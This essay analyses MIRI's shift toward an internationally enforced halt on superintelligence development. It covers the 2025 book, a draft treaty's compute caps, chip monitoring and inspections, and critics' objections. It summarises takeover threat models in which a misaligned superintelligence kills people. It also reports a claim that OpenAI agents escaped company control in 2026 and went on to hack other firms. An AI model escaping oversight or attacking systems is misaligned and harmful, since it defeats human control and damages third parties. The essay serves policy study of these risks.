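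This is convincing for the enhancement itself. But when the enhanced researchers announce that they have solved alignment, ordinary officials will again have a claim they can't check, though they would have somewhat better grounds for trusting the people who made it. Soares and Yudkowsky later argued in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, that augmented people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. That is a stronger reason to trust the researchers' motives than to think their solution is correct.

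*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) also gives a short general argument for enhancing human intelligence. Making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. The weak point is that smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner. This matters less if a halt is already in force, which is one reason to want the halt first.

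The bigger practical problem is time, because a halt of five or ten years would probably be too short for either genetic enhancement or brain emulation to help. One reader of MIRI's January update claimed that scientists already know enough gene variants to raise the IQ of embryos by about 30 points, but the resulting children would have to grow up before they could do any research. Others thought brain emulation was decades away. Some also worried that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the emulated person.

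### How much changed

| | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One exceptionally careful AI project | A coalition of states |
| By what means | A limited AGI and the technology it develops | Law, control of chips and, if necessary, military force |
| What people must solve first | Alignment, for a small set of tasks | Political agreement and verification |
| How long the safety lasts | As long as the project can stop every rival | As long as the states keep enforcing the agreement |

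The most important difference is in the third row. The old condition required someone to solve a limited form of alignment before humanity could be safe even briefly, while under the new one safety comes first and alignment can wait for decades. MIRI's end goal is much the same, a calm period in which people can get wiser before they decide what to do with superintelligence. Arbital's example of the fifty uploads already included emulated researchers, though people would now have to develop the technology without an AGI.

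The safety a halt provides is also more fragile. The danger remains, and better algorithms make a dangerous AI easier to build each year. If the computation needed for a given AI halved each year, governments would have to lower their cap on computation about a thousandfold over ten years to maintain the same level of protection. Soares also wanted them to stop the development of better chips.

Nine months earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely everywhere. The moratorium is an attempt to bring about something close to that. It would slow software progress without stopping it, since a cap that falls to compensate for better algorithms assumes that people will keep finding them. His article also gives his own answers to the questions about monitoring and force that he had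 put to Critch. He proposes an alliance of states and, as a last resort, airstrikes.

MIRI's estimates changed more than its logic did. In the discussion under MIRI's update, one participant wrote that if AI were easy to use for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world. The preference for a halt thus depends on the belief that nobody will be able to control such an AI in time.

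Whether a halt would be a pivotal act depends on the definition. It would not be one in the 2022 sense, because nobody would use an AGI to carry it out. In the broad sense, a halt that lasted until enhanced people had solved alignment would surely qualify, since it would transform humanity's prospects. A six-month pause would not, because it would change those prospects too little. An off switch that nobody has used is a closer case, but probably falls short too.

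### Objections at the time

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy, but thought MIRI was better in the longer run at research than at public persuasion. She wanted more technical and empirical work aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI labs, for instance on how to write safety standards that use sound measurements. She also expected influencing the labs to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

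By May 2024, MIRI had a Technical Governance Team, and MIRI (2024) listed her as one of two contacts in its comments to Senator Mitt Romney on a proposed framework for extreme AI risks. The team did the kind of research she had asked for, but in support of a strategy whose order of priorities she had opposed.

Another objection was that MIRI had given up on alignment too early. One commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. A field can look stuck until someone finds the right concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, until Einstein published special relativity. Soares holds a somewhat similar view. He has called alignment a fairly normal scientific problem and said he is pessimistic because almost nobody works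 on the hard parts. The objection is a good reason to fund more unusual research but a weak reason to let AI development continue, because a breakthrough might come too late.

Wei Dai worried that if MIRI staked its case on the difficulty of alignment, and alignment then seemed to make progress, the public would stop believing MIRI about anything else, even if the progress was an illusion. This might also discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. He asked why MIRI didn't put more weight on other dangers, such as people using an aligned AI badly.

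MIRI's side replied that it says what it believes and ought to lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong. It also thought that policymakers can fairly easily confirm that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, without judging whether the solution is generations away. Talk of misuse, by contrast, might encourage governments to race so that the right people get the AI first. This is a fair defence of MIRI's honesty, but it doesn't help the other groups that a mistake would also hurt. Dai's argument seems safer. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, far below Yudkowsky's estimate, and still thought it more than enough to justify a pause.

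When MIRI published its communications strategy in May, a critic objected that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments that made no testable predictions. The critic put the chance of doom below 20%. One commenter replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. Another commenter pointed out that people who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast the climate of 2040, so it is reasonable to ask MIRI for some intermediate predictions.

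## 2025 to 2026: the shutdown plan, its critics and its progress

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the short book that MIRI had planned in its communications strategy. The technology news site The Decoder quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Two months later MIRI's researchers published the full text of a proposed treaty to prevent this.

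### The book

*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) gives a short version of the same argument. AI progress will not stop at the human level. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and they will very likely be the wrong ones, because nobody knows how to give a trained network a chosen goal. It might then kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

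If this is right, it doesn't matter who builds the superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want the major powers to put all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, stop the training of more capable AIs, and ban research into more efficient methods. They suggest a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without supervision. They say that if a state refuses and builds its own datacenter, the others should be ready to destroy the datacenter as a last resort, as Yudkowsky had already proposed in TIME.

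The book immediately became a bestseller. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the book's online material, says that members of both houses also asked Yudkowsky and Soares which laws would help. The two replied that they were not policy experts, and offered a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

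MIRI had supported an off switch in early 2024, but a footnote to that draft advises against steps that only keep the option of a halt open. MIRI thought the situation was already out of hand and might not get much clearer before it was too late. The team still worked on such steps in case governments preferred them.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues borrowed many of the mechanisms from arms control treaties and describe their numbers as best guesses. The book contains little of this detail.

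The United States and China would join first, since they lead the world in AI and no agreement could work without both. They would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

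The authors would have preferred to limit what AIs can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it. They limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run instead:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
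| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit on training is lower than what developers already use. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the draft, people could go on using these models but could not improve them much.

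These rules work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is looser than the book's, though the authors say it might have to come down to eight. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of their chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

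Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the datacenter. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and ASML is the only builder of a type of machine TSMC needs. States outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips in the facilities are doing. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company could use these chips to run existing models for its customers but not to train a new one. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

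If a state suspects another of cheating, it can demand an explanation within five days. The council can call for an inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets any member sabotage or bomb facilities if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence there, even in a country outside the agreement. The attacker must explain its targets publicly and stop once the threat is gone, and the other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

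This procedure is much stronger against small states than against the two founders, the United States and China. Because the council needs consensus, either founder could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring both countries to run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the technical body learns. Each would still depend on its own ability to catch and deter the other.

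The agreement has no end date. A state can leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It is hard to imagine either founder, the United States or China, doing so. The paper acknowledges the problem, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It suggests that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

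In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues propose conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in their field, and wide agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. Yudkowsky had called a similar project unrealistic in 2017. Soares had worried that officials couldn't judge a claim to have solved alignment. The condition about agreement partly addresses this, because officials can see whether experts agree, though they still couldn't tell whether the experts were right.

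### How long the limits would hold

The main technical difficulty is that better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. Suppose an ability now takes *R* times the permitted number of operations, and the number needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. It will reach the limit after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*. Scher and colleagues take *g* = 3 from historical trends, but faster progress would shorten the time considerably.

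| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an ability that takes 100 times the limit fits under it | Years for one that takes 500 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.2 times | 25 | 34 |

One reader thought the limit on chips was too strict. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the largest training runs used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years for such a run. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, governments could safely allow more chips. But 5 × 10²⁶ is 500 times the draft's upper limit, and if training methods keep improving at the historical rate, the same result will take 500 times fewer operations in under six years. On the reader's own figures, the same 16 chips could then produce an equally capable model in about four years. The authors' main reason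 for the strict limit is that it gives governments time.

Governments could also lower the limits as algorithms improve. The head of the technical body could do so for thirty days without waiting for the council. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, governments would have to divide the limit on unmonitored chips by 243, from 16 H100s to about a fifteenth of one. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

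The draft therefore restricts research as well. States would control or ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The ban would have to be very effective. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that learning to build a safe superhuman AI could easily take thirty years. Suppose an ability now takes 100 times as much computation as the limit allows. To keep it out of reach for thirty years without lowering the limit, governments would have to hold gains in efficiency to about 17% a year, compared with the historical rate of 200%. A single invention could also use up much of that hundredfold margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that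 the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might well catch a large secret project. They are much less likely to catch a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, as the authors concede, and tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI.

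AIs that can do the research themselves would be even harder to control. The draft mainly limits training and lets people keep running finished models. According to the draft, it was not obvious in August 2025 that existing models could do much to help create a superintelligence. The draft warns that once a model can automate AI research, governments must also control what people use it for, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies stated in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are that close, the draft's judgement that the agreement would be sufficient "if implemented today" probably no longer holds without strong controls on existing models.

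### Disputes over the case for a halt

Some critics rejected the argument for a halt rather than the design of the treaty. In a review for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky had for years been sceptical of neural networks and expected other kinds of AI, yet had reached exactly the same conclusions once neural networks became the dominant approach. Collier also thought training AIs on human writing might make them safer, since that writing contains human values.

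A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the type of AI was never essential to the argument. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to end wars or greatly extend human life would be far easier to build if it did not have to care about people, and that neural networks make matters worse because nobody designs them in detail. The employee compared this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, which will predictably win even though its moves are hard to predict. The comparison assumes that people and the AI are opponents, which Collier doubts. An argument that applies to every kind of AI is also hard to test against the behaviour of any particular one.

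Others accept that the danger is real but do not accept that it is nearly certain. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) considers the book's case unproven. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "will kill everyone". For example, a superintelligence might defeat humanity and then make a deal with it, or have no goals of its own and work as a tool.

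Scher and colleagues reply that a halt doesn't require near certainty. They note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and that society takes strict precautions against much smaller risks, for instance in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument for some kind of halt, but it is less persuasive for one that lasts decades, because someone who puts the risk at 10% must also count the medical and economic benefits lost and the danger of war over enforcement. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Their case for a longer one depends on how hard alignment is.

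Many researchers hope to shorten the halt by having AIs do the alignment work. OpenAI once had a team for this purpose, and Anthropic still does. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. They admit that this approach might work if companies were much more careful, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

They also address the fear that a regime for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without an agreement, an aligned superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. The comparison is fair to readers who expect alignment to succeed, but MIRI's leaders don't, so for them the alternative to this surveillance is extinction.

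### Steps toward limits in 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist. In May 2026 MIRI answered that political will for a policy is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a change in public opinion could bring rapid action. It outlined a gradual route in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips in their own countries. They would then warn each other of major training runs, test verification methods together, and finally negotiate binding limits.

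According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control that May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the change to a series of incidents and to researchers' warnings about AI that improves itself, but adds that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The Hindustan Times article *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026) describes the obstacle as political, with American laboratories at odds with their own government and America at odds with China.

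These commitments are much weaker than what MIRI wants. A slowdown can give researchers more time, but someone still builds a superintelligence at the end. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that leading developers only delay the deadline by holding back, and promises by companies don't bind those that don't make them.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could bind everyone and are close to the off switch, and the early steps of MIRI's plan include some of the same research. But the employees asked only for the ability to slow down, not for anyone to use it yet.

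Governments have mostly responded with statements and preparations. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for restraint in the superintelligence race. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force, a new American body, held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a study of the risks and set out to create a system for reporting incidents. Such a system could give governments earlier warning, but it would not prevent anyone from training AI models.

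The politics of AI regulation in the United States also changed. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin write that it reported no new donations for the quarter before the 2026 midterm elections, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. The safety funds' success makes some regulation more likely, but a politician can support safety rules without wanting to stop AI development. The demand closest to MIRI's came from the public statement of late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

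No government had agreed to a halt by December 2026, and MIRI was still trying to persuade the public to demand one. In November it launched a campaign with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said that "the public never agreed to the risks" of the race to superintelligence. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) complained that the video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would kill anyone, so it mainly convinces viewers that extinction is bad. Another user thought this was fine, because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could kill everyone.
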